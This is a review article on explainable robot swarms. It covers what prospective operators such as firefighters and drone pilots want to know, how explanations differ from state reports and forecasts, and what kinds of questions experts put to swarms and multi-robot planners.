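# Explainable robot swarms: what operators want explained and how explanations are produced

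## Robot swarms, the people who supervise them, and what counts as an explanation

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that each act on what they sense nearby and on messages from their neighbours, with no central controller and no plan for the group as a whole. Engineers have proposed swarms for search and rescue, environmental monitoring, exploration and military reconnaissance, because a swarm can grow or shrink and can keep working after some of its members fail. This design also makes swarms difficult to supervise. When the group does something unexpected, no robot has a record of why. Research on explainable swarms studies what supervisors want to know, where in the swarm the causes lie, how to put those causes into words, and whether the explanations help.

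Flocking is the clearest example of a swarm behaviour that no robot's program contains an instruction to produce. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) summarises a model by the biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues in which each member of a group moves away from neighbours that come too close, turns to face the same way as others nearby, and moves towards those that are far off. A hundred drones following these three rules will form a flock that holds together and turns as one.

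Suppose this flock is flying north and a building stands in front of its eastern flank. The drones on that side sense the wall and veer west. Their neighbours align with them, then their neighbours' neighbours, and soon all hundred are heading west, though most never sensed the building. The turn is an emergent behaviour, a group-level pattern that results from the robots' interactions and that no single robot's rules contain. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can fully explain such a pattern from its parts, but the definition does not depend on the answer.

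A multi-robot team is often small, and unlike the robots in a swarm, its members have explicit individual tasks or plans, frequently assigned by a central computer. Researchers often call such teams swarms. In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca (2026) objects to the label for a virtual-reality system with three real and six virtual robots, classing it as closer to a multi-robot system than to a true swarm because a control centre connected all the robots. The distinction matters for explanation because a planner's record may show why robot 4 of a team went to the north gate, but no such record exists for the flock's turn.

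Barca concedes that keeping a human in charge of a swarm probably requires some centralisation and some view of the swarm's global state. A swarm in the strict sense has neither, so a swarm with an operator only partly fits that definition.

### Why a swarm still has an operator

The operator is the person who supervises the swarm and can redirect it or step in. Barca gives several reasons to keep one. Objectives change during a mission, and someone has to update them for the robots. A person can also reason about unfamiliar situations, notice and correct failures, supply information that the robots' sensors cannot pick up, and take responsibility for high-risk decisions. The operator can do all this without steering each machine by hand. Steering by hand would be unworkable at the scales now in use; Barca cites a system in which one person supervised 174 ground and air vehicles.

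Operators have four main ways to influence a swarm. They can choose a behaviour or algorithm for the robots to run, adjust the parameters of the one already running, alter the robots' surroundings (such as by placing virtual beacons that attract or repel them), or control a few robots as leaders that the others follow. Most of these methods act on the group indirectly. For example, changing a drone flock's preferred spacing alters how each drone responds to its neighbours, and the effect on the flock depends on how the drones then interact with each other and the terrain. An operator who does not know why the flock is misbehaving has little basis for deciding which parameter to change, or whether to change any.

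In a simulated task from Roundtree and colleagues, one operator supervised four groups, each of 200 uncrewed aircraft, over about two square kilometres of city. Each group had to find the most valuable site within 500 metres of its hub, move the hub there, and then repeat the process. Scouts reported sites to the hub, and the group's members exchanged information to reach consensus, or agreement on one option. A site reached quorum when an estimated 30 per cent of the group had identified it. The operator could help a group towards a better site and had to stop two groups from moving to the same one.

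Suppose a swarm increasingly favours a mediocre site. The operator can intervene or wait, and waiting is sometimes right because a swarm may need time to settle before it receives a new command (researchers call this neglect benevolence). The better choice depends on why support is growing. The scouts may not have found a better site yet, or they may have found one and misjudged its value. A map showing how many aircraft favour each site looks the same in both cases.

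Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, warns that the person nearest an automated system tends to take the blame for failures produced by a much wider group of designers, managers and procedures. Drawing on earlier work in ethics, Longo holds that a human supervisor closes this gap between blame and responsibility only under several conditions, including real power to affect the outcome and access to the relevant knowledge. An operator who can stop a swarm but cannot find out why it acted meets only some of these conditions.

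### Explanations, state reports and forecasts

An explanation answers a question about why something happened. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which brought findings from philosophy and psychology into computer science, argues that people seldom want the complete list of causes. They usually ask contrastive questions, which are about why one thing happened rather than another. Which causes belong in the answer depends on the alternative they have in mind, which they often leave unstated.

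In the flock example, the right explanation depends on which alternative the operator has in mind. The building in the flock's path explains why it went west rather than continuing north, but not why it went west rather than east. To answer the second question, an explanation has to add that the wall stood in front of the eastern flank, that the drones there met it first and veered away, and that the alignment rule carried their turn through the rest of the flock.

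Two other kinds of statement are easy to mistake for explanations. A state report describes what the swarm is doing or has found without giving a cause, for example "the flock has turned west, and 90 of its 100 drones hold the new heading." A forecast describes what will happen next, for example "the flock will clear the building in forty seconds." Both can be more useful to an operator than any explanation. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a display that showed where each robot would be 20 seconds later, but not why it was moving there. Operators who had that display and a delayed communication link performed as well as operators with no delay.

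Still, the three are not interchangeable. At one of the autonomy levels Barca describes, the swarm works mostly on its own and notifies the operator of important events. These notifications can be accurate and prompt, but an operator who reads them all may not know why any of the events occurred.

The definition by cause is wider than the one many researchers use. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies committee report on people who work with AI systems, defines explanations as information about the rationale behind the explainer's own actions or decisions, generally given afterwards to improve the questioner's understanding of how the explainer reasons. That definition suits a program that has reasoning to report. But a flock turns west because of causes scattered over many drones and several moments, without any rationale, so if only a rationale counted as an explanation, the turn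 could not be explained.

Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, explained their conclusions by printing the chain of rules that had led to them. In the same report, the National Academies credit these traces with improving both trust and insight, but also cite Miller's criticism that they rested on a narrow idea of what makes a good explanation for people. At worst, the traces gave more detail than anyone had asked for. The equivalent for a swarm would list every rule that each of several hundred robots applied at every moment. Even if the list were accurate, no operator would finish reading it. A workable explanation of a swarm therefore has to be selective, and a contrastive question at least gives a basis for choosing what to include.

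### Where explanation sits within transparency

Transparency is a broader notion, the extent to which a system lets its operator understand what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Roundtree and colleagues list earlier definitions, which differ on whether transparency is a process, a mechanism, an emergent characteristic, an explanation or a quality of an interface.

In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) try to clarify the terminology for swarms. They attribute the confusion partly to the overlap between interpretability and explainability, which some authors use as synonyms. In their architecture, transparency is the overarching concept, and interpretability, explainability and predictability are separate parts of it. Transparency contributes to situation awareness, which makes effective and trustworthy teamwork between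 people and swarms possible.

Situation awareness is a term from the study of pilots and other operators of complex machines. Mica Endsley's standard account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, by Jessie Chen and colleagues, turns these levels into requirements for an interface. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), the interface first presents the robot's current state, goal and intended action. It then adds the reasoning behind the action and the limitations the robot took into account, and finally the expected outcomes, with the chance of failure and the uncertainty of the prediction.

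The two schemes fit together fairly well. Explainability serves the second level, since it concerns reasons, and predictability serves the third. Interpretability, which in machine learning usually refers to how easily a person can understand a model or its output, is necessary at every level, since even perception fails if the operator can't read the state report.

Whether explanations help during a mission is more contentious. The National Academies divide transparency into a display that supports understanding in real time and explainability, which concerns the factors behind an action after the fact. In the committee's opinion, operators under time pressure will rely mainly on the display, while explanations will mostly improve the mental model they bring to later situations. This is plausible, but an experiment described in the same report provides some evidence against it. Mercado and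 colleagues (2016) studied people who managed several uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software agent. When the interface added the agent's reasoning to the basic information, correct use of the agent rose by 11 per cent and correct rejection of it by 12 per cent.

That agent, however, had reasoning to show. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* notes that the transparency model depends on an agent having beliefs, goals and intentions. A single drone might loosely fit that description, but the flock does not, because nothing at the level of the flock corresponds to an intention to go west. The designer of a swarm interface can fill the first level by counting and averaging, and the third by simulating the robots forward, but someone has to construct the second from what the individual robots sensed, exchanged and did.

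### What makes swarms harder, and how the research area formed

Before Hepworth and colleagues proposed their architecture, Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019) asked in *Transparency* what happens when designers apply ideas about transparency from ordinary machines to swarms. They observed that earlier work on human-swarm transparency had assumed perfect communication. They expected real systems to fall short of that because a person can process only so much information from many robots, emergent behaviour varies with the environment, and bandwidth is limited.

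Later findings partly support the worry about numbers. In a task with four groups of 200 aircraft, Roundtree and colleagues compared a display that showed every aircraft with an abstract one that represented each group as a whole. The abstract display was more transparent and led to better performance, and operators of differing ability did about equally well with it. But the same article reports that in another study, where operators had to send a swarm to some places and keep it away from others, abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots. Hiding individual robots therefore does not always help, and it can make a group's behaviour harder to explain, because the cause may lie with a few robots that the display has averaged away.

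Teaching operators the rules is not enough for them to predict a swarm's behavior, because that behavior also varies with the environment. Someone who knows all three flocking rules still cannot tell from them alone whether the flock will turn, because that depends on where the buildings are. Barca notes that communication delays make it hard for an operator to grasp even the current state of a remote swarm, and that in military settings an adversary may jam the radio link. Sending an explanation over that link takes more data than sending a position on a map, because the explanation may need to include the observations that led a robot to move, as well as the move.

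Explanation became a topic in its own right only after 2020. Some of this work took place at the University of Southampton, where a project on human-swarm partnerships in extreme environments drew up requirements for trustworthy interaction. A follow-up project aimed to develop a system that would assess how critical a situation is and decide what to display, how, when and why. *Enabling trustworthiness in human-swarm systems through a digital twin* reports interviews with experienced drone operators about trust and a survey of swarm experts about explainability. It also describes a simulated disaster-response platform that can meet the requirements from both. The area got its name, "xSwarm", from *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023), an expert survey that also reported a lack of foundational research.

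Research on explainable swarms remains a small area. Barca reviews work on human-swarm interaction published since the field's first survey in 2016, and most of the review covers how people give commands, whether by gesture, touch, voice, eye movement, virtual reality or brain signals. Barca discusses transparency in a few sentences near the end, under the heading of trust, and recommends making the swarm's decision-making more visible to the user and showing how confident or uncertain its output is. A review organised around control would give explanation little space anyway, so this brief treatment is weak evidence that the area is small. Barca also complains that researchers have tried most interaction methods only in simulation or on a handful of robots, which is harder to dismiss. Large real-world deployments, where an operator would most need an explanation, are scarce.

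## What prospective operators have said they need

Few swarms are in use, so researchers have hardly any swarm operators to interview. They have instead asked people who might one day work with a swarm, such as firefighters, drone pilots, warehouse staff and bridge inspectors. These people want to know where the robots are, what condition they are in and what they have found. They also want to know why the swarm did what it did, and they want assurance that it will stay within limits, for instance that it won't injure anyone or make a fire worse.

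Research on the human side of swarm supervision is thin. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, Steane, Oakes and colleagues (2023) reviewed 55 papers and sorted them into five themes: ways of interacting, interface design, management of the partnership, monitoring of the operator, and trust. Explanation was not a separate theme, and they found very little guidance for designers. They also found that operators shift between direct control and supervision during a mission, and that long spells of supervision can lead to boredom and a loss of awareness. Joseph Lyons and colleagues have since written an article on the human-centred challenges of human-swarm interaction. It appeared in *The road forward with swarm systems*, a theme issue edited by Abbass and Mostaghim (2025), which groups human-swarm teaming with ethics under social integration.

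*Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues, 2020) covers the widest range of prospective users, with 37 people in three lines of work. In mutual shaping, developers learn about a job from the people who do it, and those people learn about the technology while its design is still open. The researchers held focus groups with 23 staff of two British fire services and one Spanish one, and with six bridge engineers and inspectors. They also interviewed eight people about storage, in seven settings that ranged from a food bank to space missions. Each session began with the participants' own work and its difficulties. The researchers then explained swarm robotics, described some imagined uses and asked for reactions.

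### Requests for state

Firefighters told Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues that putting out a fire is often easier than finding it. The first report may contain the wrong address or a false assurance that nobody is trapped. More than half of the firefighters selected locating victims, assessing risk, mapping and providing communication links as useful jobs for robots, while far fewer selected extinguishing the fire. They also wanted the robots' information summarized, because crews at an incident already have too much to take in.

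The bridge inspectors similarly worried that a swarm that photographed everything would flag more possible defects than they could check during an inspection. A single detection was also of limited use to them, because the seriousness of a crack depends on how it has changed since the last visit.

*Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, by Clark, Naiseh and colleagues, gives a more detailed list, drawn from eleven professionals who develop, operate or manage uncrewed vehicles for defence and maritime organisations. In a three-hour online workshop, three small groups each invented a mission, set out its limits and named what would affect their trust in the swarm. The missions were reconnaissance, delivering medical supplies and evacuating casualties. The researchers merged these into a single case in which a hurricane has struck a settlement and trapped some residents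 in the debris. A drone swarm has to find them, judge their condition and advise where to send ground rescue vehicles.

In the hurricane case, one person, the operator, manages the swarm, and another, the analyst, handles what it finds. Before the search, the operator assigns drones to blocks of airspace and to tasks. During the search, the operator receives the drones' positions, current activity, next intended moves, battery levels, connections and structural condition. The analyst receives images, the positions of casualties and hazards, and any blocked routes, then ranks the casualties by urgency and chooses where the rescuers should go. Both see how uncertain the swarm's information is and can ask for more detail. The analyst can also use a running log to keep track of what the swarm has done.

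None of these messages gives a reason. The intended moves are forecasts, and the rest is state information. Reasons may be missing because the operator has already assigned the drones and so knows why a given drone is in a given block. In that respect, the hurricane swarm resembles a multi-robot team.

In *Drone Swarms in Forest Firefighting* (Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues, 2020), three unit commanders and five drone-trained firefighters from two Swedish fire departments moved plastic cubes around a printed map to show how they would fight a forest fire. They did this first with the single drone they already had and then with an imagined swarm. With the swarm, they switched between the whole swarm, a part of it, a single drone and a sensor on that drone. The researchers warned that this switching could add to the operator's mental strain. A display for such an operator has to report state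 at each of these levels.

### From an operator's goals to a list of information

Some of what participants ask for in a workshop may never affect what anyone does. Goal-directed task analysis, a method associated with Endsley's work on situation awareness, ties each information need to a decision. The analyst identifies the operator's goals and divides them into subgoals. For each subgoal, the analyst works out which decisions the operator must make and what the operator has to perceive, understand and project to make them.

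In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) used the method to design a tablet interface for a swarm of 20 simulated robots searching for a target. The robots could not detect certain hazards, such as a spreading fire, and any robot that entered one stopped working. The operator received alerts about the hazards and could tap cells on a map to make the robots avoid those cells, or swipe to push nearby robots in some direction.

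An invented example for this task shows how the chain runs:

- **Goal:** bring as many working robots as possible to the target.
- **Subgoal:** keep the robots out of a spreading fire.
- **Decision:** mark the cells around the fire now, or push the nearest robots away first?
- **Information:** where the fire and the robots are (perception), which robots are heading into danger (understanding), and whether they will get there before the operator can finish marking the cells (projection).

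Wattearachchi and colleagues identified six categories of information: the location of the robots and the target, the robots' motion, progress over time, the status of moving or changing obstacles, the loss of robots, and the trapping of robots. All six describe the state of the robots or their surroundings, and none covers the reasons for the robots' behaviour. In a trial with 31 people, mostly students, at least one robot came close to the target in 98 per cent of tasks, and more than half of the robots reached it in nearly 67 per cent. In nearly 94 per cent of tasks, more than half of the robots were still working at the end. Everyone used the same interface, so these results can't show whether giving reasons would have helped.

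Whether a list of operators' needs includes reasons depends on which decisions the analyst considers. Suppose a cluster of robots stops short of the target. They may be stuck behind cells that the operator marked, in which case a swipe could free them. Or they may have gathered at a spot that one of them wrongly rated as promising, since each robot shares its best position with its neighbours. A swipe would then move them for a few seconds before the same information drew them back. The operator needs to know the cause to choose an action. The tablet interface partly avoids this problem by colouring trapped robots yellow, so the operator doesn't have to work out that they are trapped, but this works only for faults the designers foresaw.

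### Requests for reasons

In the storage interviews, a large retailer made the clearest request for reasons. Its representative told Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues that the company would not trust a swarm, because it could not know at any moment where everything in the warehouse was and why it was there. The company also disliked not knowing where information and behaviour inside the swarm came from. Across the seven settings studied, only this retailer refused the proposed system outright.

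The retailer already had a centrally controlled robotic warehouse with a constantly updated list of locations. That system places fast-moving stock according to how soon someone is likely to need it, and much of the rest at random. So the answer to "why is this box here?" may sometimes be only that the system picked an empty place. The retailer seems to have valued being able to trace each position to a known rule, even when there was no particular reason for that position.

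Drone pilots brought up reasons more often, usually when discussing faults. For *Trustworthy UAV Relationships* (2022), Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six operators with between 6 and 400 logged flying hours. Their interview method, taken from research on airline pilots, covers what a person already knew, what they did and what information was available. The researchers added questions about trust. Each operator described a real flight and, at the end, speculated about swarms.

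Most operators said that trust grew with time spent flying the aircraft. It could also fall quickly. One said that if a drone suddenly turned round and the team was not sure why, they would be more likely to take over and bring it down. Another recalled being relieved when a fault was traced to the autopilot's manufacturer, because it meant the team's own work had been sound. A third said that flight controllers log so much data that the team can usually get a good idea of what went wrong.

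In these accounts, giving operators reasons can prevent an unnecessary intervention during a flight and restore trust after a fault. Steane and colleagues describe the same risk of unnecessary intervention for swarms. Wind can make a swarm behave badly, which lowers the operator's trust and leads them to step in needlessly. Telling the operator that wind is the cause might be enough to prevent this.

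In the same interviews, one operator imagined that half of the drones had landed. The operator would want to know whether the drones at the edge of the area had landed as a precaution while the others were still far enough away to carry on. This is a contrastive question, since it asks why some drones landed and others did not. A map of the landed drones might suggest the answer but would not provide it.

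The same operator thought people should learn about such situations in training, probably in simulation, before encountering them on a mission. If a swarm's standard procedure is to land when a crewed aircraft approaches, an operator who knows this can explain the landing without help. The operator would still need to know that an aircraft was approaching and which drones had detected it.

Another operator did not want to hear about a swarm that was working as it should. When a drone failed, this operator wanted to know what it and all the others would do next. This suggests that just after a failure, an operator may care more about what will happen next than about why the failure occurred.

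### Requests for assurance

Much of what people told Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues was about whether a swarm would behave acceptably at all. Firefighters wanted robots that worked every time and stayed out of their way. Fifteen of them preferred semi-autonomous robots, and in discussion they wanted a human to remain responsible for decisions. They gave the example of a robot that opens a window and feeds the fire with oxygen. Participants from the museum worried about battery fires, people tripping over robots, and collisions with objects in the collection. Those from an industrial warehouse wanted the system to pass safety regulations, which did not yet exist for swarms. Of the two space experts, one thought swarms would always be too unpredictable for missions, while the other thought enough development and testing could make them trustworthy.

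Explanations do little to meet these requests. An account of why the robot opened the window would help an investigator, but only after the fire had spread. Assurance has to cover every mission the swarm might fly, so it must come mainly from testing, formal proof, regulation and limits built into the system. In the hurricane case, drones that lose their connections follow instructions the operator set in advance, such as patrolling their area until contact returns. Engineers can also run formal models during a mission to predict trouble. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues tested this approach with 180 participants in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*.

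Reasons and assurance sometimes overlap. The rule that drones land when an aircraft approaches explains why they have come down, and the operator can also use it to predict what they will do next time. Discussions of meaningful human control, the idea that people should keep real authority over autonomous systems, also combine the two. As Steane and colleagues summarise them, the system must respond to the intentions of its operators or designers, and it must be possible to trace an outcome back to a person who designed or operated it. The first requirement is a matter of assurance, and the second calls for some account of how the outcome came about.

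### How much of this is explanation

Few of the things these people asked for were explanations in the strict sense of answers to why-questions. None of the six categories behind the tablet interface fit that description, nor did any of the messages in the hurricane case. None of the firefighters' six requirements for trust was a request for reasons. The closest was accountability, by which they meant storing the robots' data with timestamps for use in internal investigations. An investigator could later build an explanation from that record. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues went further and concluded that people should be able to query a swarm and receive an understandable answer. This is a sensible extension, but it came from the researchers rather than the firefighters.

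The share was somewhat larger among the drone operators, though difficult to measure. Parnell and colleagues sorted the interview material into categories, and fault diagnosis accounted for 4 of the 48 references in the discussions of trust in swarms. This figure is uncertain because two other specialists who coded samples of the interviews at first agreed with the main researcher only about 40 per cent of the time, though agreement rose to 72 and 65 per cent after discussion. The categories also don't separate state from reasons. For example, a remark about needing to find out quickly what is going wrong appears under the status of the aircraft, although it involves looking for a cause.

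The low share may also reflect what the researchers described to people. In the storage interviews, they described the swarm as a box that sorted stock and returned items on request, without explaining what happened inside. Few people will ask why a robot made a choice if they have not been told that it makes choices. The bridge inspectors did not raise transparency when discussing the scenarios, and Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues suggest that the swarm had few decisions to explain because it only collected data. People would probably have asked different questions about a swarm that chose which casualty to help first.

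Researchers do not always distinguish explaining a swarm's behaviour from reporting its state. Clark and colleagues list as an open problem how explainability could help an operator monitor a swarm's status and activities, though a good display of state could do this without giving any reasons. They also note that nobody yet knew which questions an explainable swarm should answer. A later survey of 26 swarm experts tried to identify those questions.

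### Asking people about a system they have never used

Almost all of these respondents were imagining what they would need. None of the six drone operators had flown a swarm, and in 2020 Bjurling and colleagues knew of no drone swarm in active operation anywhere. They discuss this as the "envisioned world problem." A new technology changes the work it is used for, so people's present views may not fit the work they end up doing. Different groups imagine different futures, their visions leave out most of the detail and may contradict the evidence, and supporters of a design can be overconfident that they have foreseen its effects.

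Some interviewees responded to features that the interviewer had not described. A supermarket employee worried that the storage swarm would get in the way if it used drones, and the retailer assumed that the swarm would need a period of learning before it worked properly. Opinions also changed within a single session. Before the firefighters heard about swarms, three of them thought many robots would be more useful than a few or only one. Afterwards, ten did. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues count this as a success for mutual shaping, and perhaps it was, but a preference that one presentation can change is weak evidence of what someone would want after a year of use.

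Experience with single drones may mislead operators in another way. A pilot who can investigate every odd movement of one aircraft may expect to do the same with fifty. Steane and colleagues note that many swarm interface designs already draw on research on pilots and single drones, although a swarm produces far more data and demands much more multitasking.

Prospective operators are still worth asking because they know the work, even if they are unfamiliar with swarms. Bjurling and colleagues recommend starting from present tasks and constraints and asking how a swarm would change them, rather than building the technology first and leaving users to adapt. Much of what the respondents said draws on experience. Firefighters know that early reports are often wrong, that they have little time to read a screen, and that an investigation may follow. Even the half-landed swarm has a basis in current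 practice, since the Swedish fire departments already land their drone immediately when warned of an incoming aircraft.

What prospective operators say about their present work therefore deserves more weight than their opinions about particular features of a swarm. Later research has moved closer to the supervisor's job. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine drone pilots about when and how they would intervene during highly automated flight. Researchers could also have people supervise a simulated swarm for an hour and then ask what they could not work out. The tablet study could have done this, since each participant completed six missions, but it measured performance and situational awareness. Asking participants which of the robots' actions had puzzled them would have produced a list of why-questions from people who had supervised a swarm, if only a simulated one.

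## The questions a swarm is expected to answer

*Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, the survey that gave the research area its name, contains the most detailed list of questions for a swarm. Mohammad Naiseh, Mohammad Soorati and Sarvapali Ramchurn compiled the list by describing two imaginary failures to 26 experts, who build swarms rather than supervise them, and sorting the replies into six categories. The largest category was consensus. Nearly all the questions printed under it are about how far the robots agree rather than why, so they call for a report of the swarm's state rather than an explanation.

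### Two failures and six categories

The researchers recruited participants through two mailing lists, one for an interest group on multi-agent systems and one for a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. Thirty-two people opened the online questionnaire. The researchers excluded four who had worked on swarms for less than a year and two who did not finish. That left 26 people: 12 researchers, six doctoral students, two lecturers and six people who worked in industry.

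The questionnaire began with questions about the respondents' own experience with swarms, what usually makes swarms fail, and what behaviour would worry them. It then described two failures in the hurricane case, in which drones search for trapped residents. In the first, the swarm suddenly stops on the way to its destination. In the second, it searches an area and misses some of the casualties. The experts suggested why each failure might have happened and wrote the questions they would ask to debug it. Naiseh and colleagues then counted how often each category appeared in the explanations and in the debugging questions.

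| Category | Explanations | Debugging questions | One of the experts' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | "How many robots detected the casualties?" |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | "Why did the swarm follow this route, not another one?" |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | "What is the synchronisation status between swarm agents?" |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | "What if cluster c1 were to do task t1 rather than task t2?" |
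| Hardware | 16 | 5 | "What is the limitation of the swarm sensors?" |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | "How is the swarm size selected?" |

The counts add up to 100 explanations and 57 questions. They record mentions rather than people, so one talkative expert may account for several.

Communication and hardware together make up 35 of the 100 explanations the experts gave but only 11 of the 57 questions they asked. This may be because they asked about things they could see, such as a stationary swarm, and explained them by causes they couldn't see, such as a weak link or a poor sensor. If so, the category of a question is a poor guide to the category of its answer, and an operator who asks about the route may need to hear about a sensor.

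### How many robots agree

Naiseh and colleagues regard consensus as a key difference between swarms and other multi-agent systems, because it lets an observer treat the swarm as a single entity. Their experts wanted to know what share of the robots held the same view, how many had detected the casualties, and which features of a casualty the robots had agreed on. One expert asked whether the swarm's decisions were fragmenting, whether one decision dominated, and how the robots' opinions would change over time.

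The question about how opinion will evolve requires a forecast, and the others require reports of the swarm's state. According to the survey, experts also asked why the swarm had made a particular decision. None of the printed consensus questions is of this kind, so readers cannot tell how many of the 18 asked for a cause.

These questions can still help someone find a cause. Suppose 40 drones search an area with six casualties and report only five. If no drone detected the sixth person, the likely causes are poor sensors or a gap in coverage. If two drones detected the person but the swarm didn't report it, the fault more likely lies in the communication links between drones or in the rule they use to agree on a detection. The person debugging the swarm can use the number of detections to decide where to look next, even though it doesn't explain the omission.

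Operators also need separate counts of the robots that detected something and the robots that agree it is there. Robots in a swarm pass information to their neighbours, so 30 drones in a swarm of 40 may agree that a casualty is present because one drone saw something and the other 29 accepted its message. An operator told only that 75 per cent of the swarm agrees could mistake one observation for 30.

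Longo similarly distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct and audit what a swarm did, from explainability, which supplies reasons suited to the situation. Good records would be enough to answer most of the printed consensus questions, but someone would still have to work out from those records why the drones disagreed.

### What different forms of question require

Only two of the 12 sample questions that Naiseh and colleagues list beside their counts begin with "why", and both concern scheduling. Other research suggests that why-questions are also uncommon for other kinds of robots. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Half of the prompts asked specifically for questions that would require the robot to explain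 itself, but only 9.8 per cent of the questions collected were why-questions. Questions about the details of what the robot had done were the most common, at 21.4 per cent.

The participants also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each of their questions. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating of the 12 categories. The highest ratings went to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical difficulties and how it made sure its actions were correct. A household robot differs greatly from a drone swarm, and nobody in the study was responsible for the robot's work. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that why-questions matter most to users just because researchers study them most.

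When an operator asks why something happened, an investigator can start from the event itself. If the swarm stops, the investigator can find the moment the first drone slowed down and work backwards through that drone's sensor readings and messages. A why-not question has no such starting point. If the swarm fails to report the sixth casualty, no log entry marks the omission, so the investigator has to establish what a report would have required and which of those conditions was not met.

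*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents a way to answer users' questions about robots that learned their behavior by trial and error and act only on local observations. A program first simulates many missions and records which robots completed which tasks, and in what order. When a user asks why certain robots do not complete a task in a given situation, the program compares that situation with the simulated cases in which they did complete it, and looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates the two. The answer might be that another task has to be done first.

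Because the robots share no clock, the records sometimes don't show which of two tasks came first. The program then marks a condition as one that "may" be needed. In the largest warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to questions about when robots perform a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so nobody could act on them. More generally, a condition that separates success from failure in simulated missions may occur alongside the cause without being the cause. The method suits robots with distinct tasks, and Boggess and colleagues tested it with no more than nine robots, so it is closer to explaining a multi-robot team than a flock.

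What-if questions ask about a situation that has not occurred. One swarm expert wanted to know what would happen if a cluster of drones took on a different task. Before a mission, the answer is a forecast that helps the operator choose between schedules. Afterwards, the same question can test a suspected cause. If the swarm missed a casualty and someone blames the small number of drones in that area, a counterfactual simulation can repeat the mission with more drones there. If the swarm still misses the casualty, the number of drones was probably not the cause.

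The wording of a question does not always show what answer the person needs. Someone who asks "How many robots detected the casualties?" may just want a number, or may already suspect the sensors. Some why-questions also leave out the alternative the person has in mind. In the household study, only 28 per cent of why-questions stated one, such as why the robot packed an orange and not some other fruit. For the rest, a robot would have to infer the alternative, perhaps from the other fruit on the table. There are fewer clues when a swarm stops. The operator may be asking why it stopped instead of continuing, why it stopped there instead of further on, or why all the drones stopped instead of a few.

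### What planners' developers ask

Robots that follow a central plan raise somewhat different questions. *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning* (Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) studied programs that compute collision-free routes for many robots at once. The researchers interviewed four experts for about an hour each: two who worked on warehouses, one on mining, construction and transport, and one on computer games. Ten more experts then completed a questionnaire, and the researchers stopped recruiting when the replies no longer produced new kinds of question or explanation.

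The resulting list has 23 kinds of why-question, some taken from earlier papers. Thirteen concern the plan, for example why a robot waits at some point or why an area is congested. Three concern a metric (the score the planner uses to compare plans), three concern consistency (behaviour that recurs across different problems), and three concern the algorithm. The last concerns design, namely why the job needs so many robots.

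All 23 questions are why-questions partly because Brandao and colleagues reworded some of them. When an expert asked what to change in the input to get some behaviour, the researchers rewrote the question to ask why the behaviour had not occurred, with the required change as the explanation. This is reasonable, since knowing what would have changed an outcome is a large part of knowing why it happened. But it means the list is not evidence that users of planners ask only for reasons. The xSwarm survey kept the experts' questions closer to their original wording, so it still includes many requests for state information.

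Brandao and colleagues also list explanations separately from questions, so a question about the plan can have an answer about something else. For example, a robot may be late because its motor failed, because the map has a choke point, or because the planner gave other robots priority. The xSwarm survey uses the same six headings for both questions and explanations.

A simple procedure can answer some contrastive questions about a planned team. If a user asks why a robot took one path rather than another, a prototype by Brandao and colleagues forces the robot onto the other path, computes a new plan for the whole team and compares the scores. The explanation may be that the alternative scored worse, or that the scores are equal and the planner happened to find the chosen path, in which case the user need not look for a deeper reason. A second prototype searches for the priority that the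 robot would need for the user's expected path to become the best one.

Several experts complained that these explanations concentrated on one robot or one pair and left out the effects on the others. Several also said that congestion or a collision often begins with a single "core event", such as a robot blocking a path, which then delays one robot after another. They wanted explanations to identify that event. The same request would apply to a flock that turns because a few drones met a wall.

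### Questions that assume a plan

Many of the questions about planned teams still make sense for a swarm, but some lose their subject.

| Category in Brandao and colleagues | Example | What is left when no plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Why is this plan infeasible? | Nothing to be feasible or infeasible; questions about waiting, deadlock and congestion remain |
| Metric | Why is this plan sub-optimal? | No plan to score, but someone can still measure the mission's outcome and compare it with a benchmark |
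| Consistency | Why is there always congestion in this area? | The whole question |
| Algorithm | Why does the algorithm take so long to find a path? | A question about the robots' rules, such as why they take so long to agree |
| Design | Why do I need this many agents? | The whole question |

The path question changes most when no planner chooses the route. An operator could just as naturally ask "Why did these robots go west when I expected them to go north?" about a flock as about a warehouse team. If a planner chose the route, the answer can be that the northern route scored worse. In a flock, no program compared the two routes, so that answer would describe a choice that was never made.

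The swarm experts often referred to plans, although Naiseh and colleagues had set out to exclude systems whose robots carry out explicit individual and group plans. One expert suggested that the stationary swarm was charging its batteries according to the initial plan, and another that the original schedule had allocated too few robots to the search. Path planning and scheduling together account for 36 of the 100 explanations and 22 of the 57 questions. Some of these would apply to a swarm in the strict sense, because a drone can avoid an obstacle without a plan, but an expert who asks why a cluster "is assigned" to a task assumes that someone assigned it.

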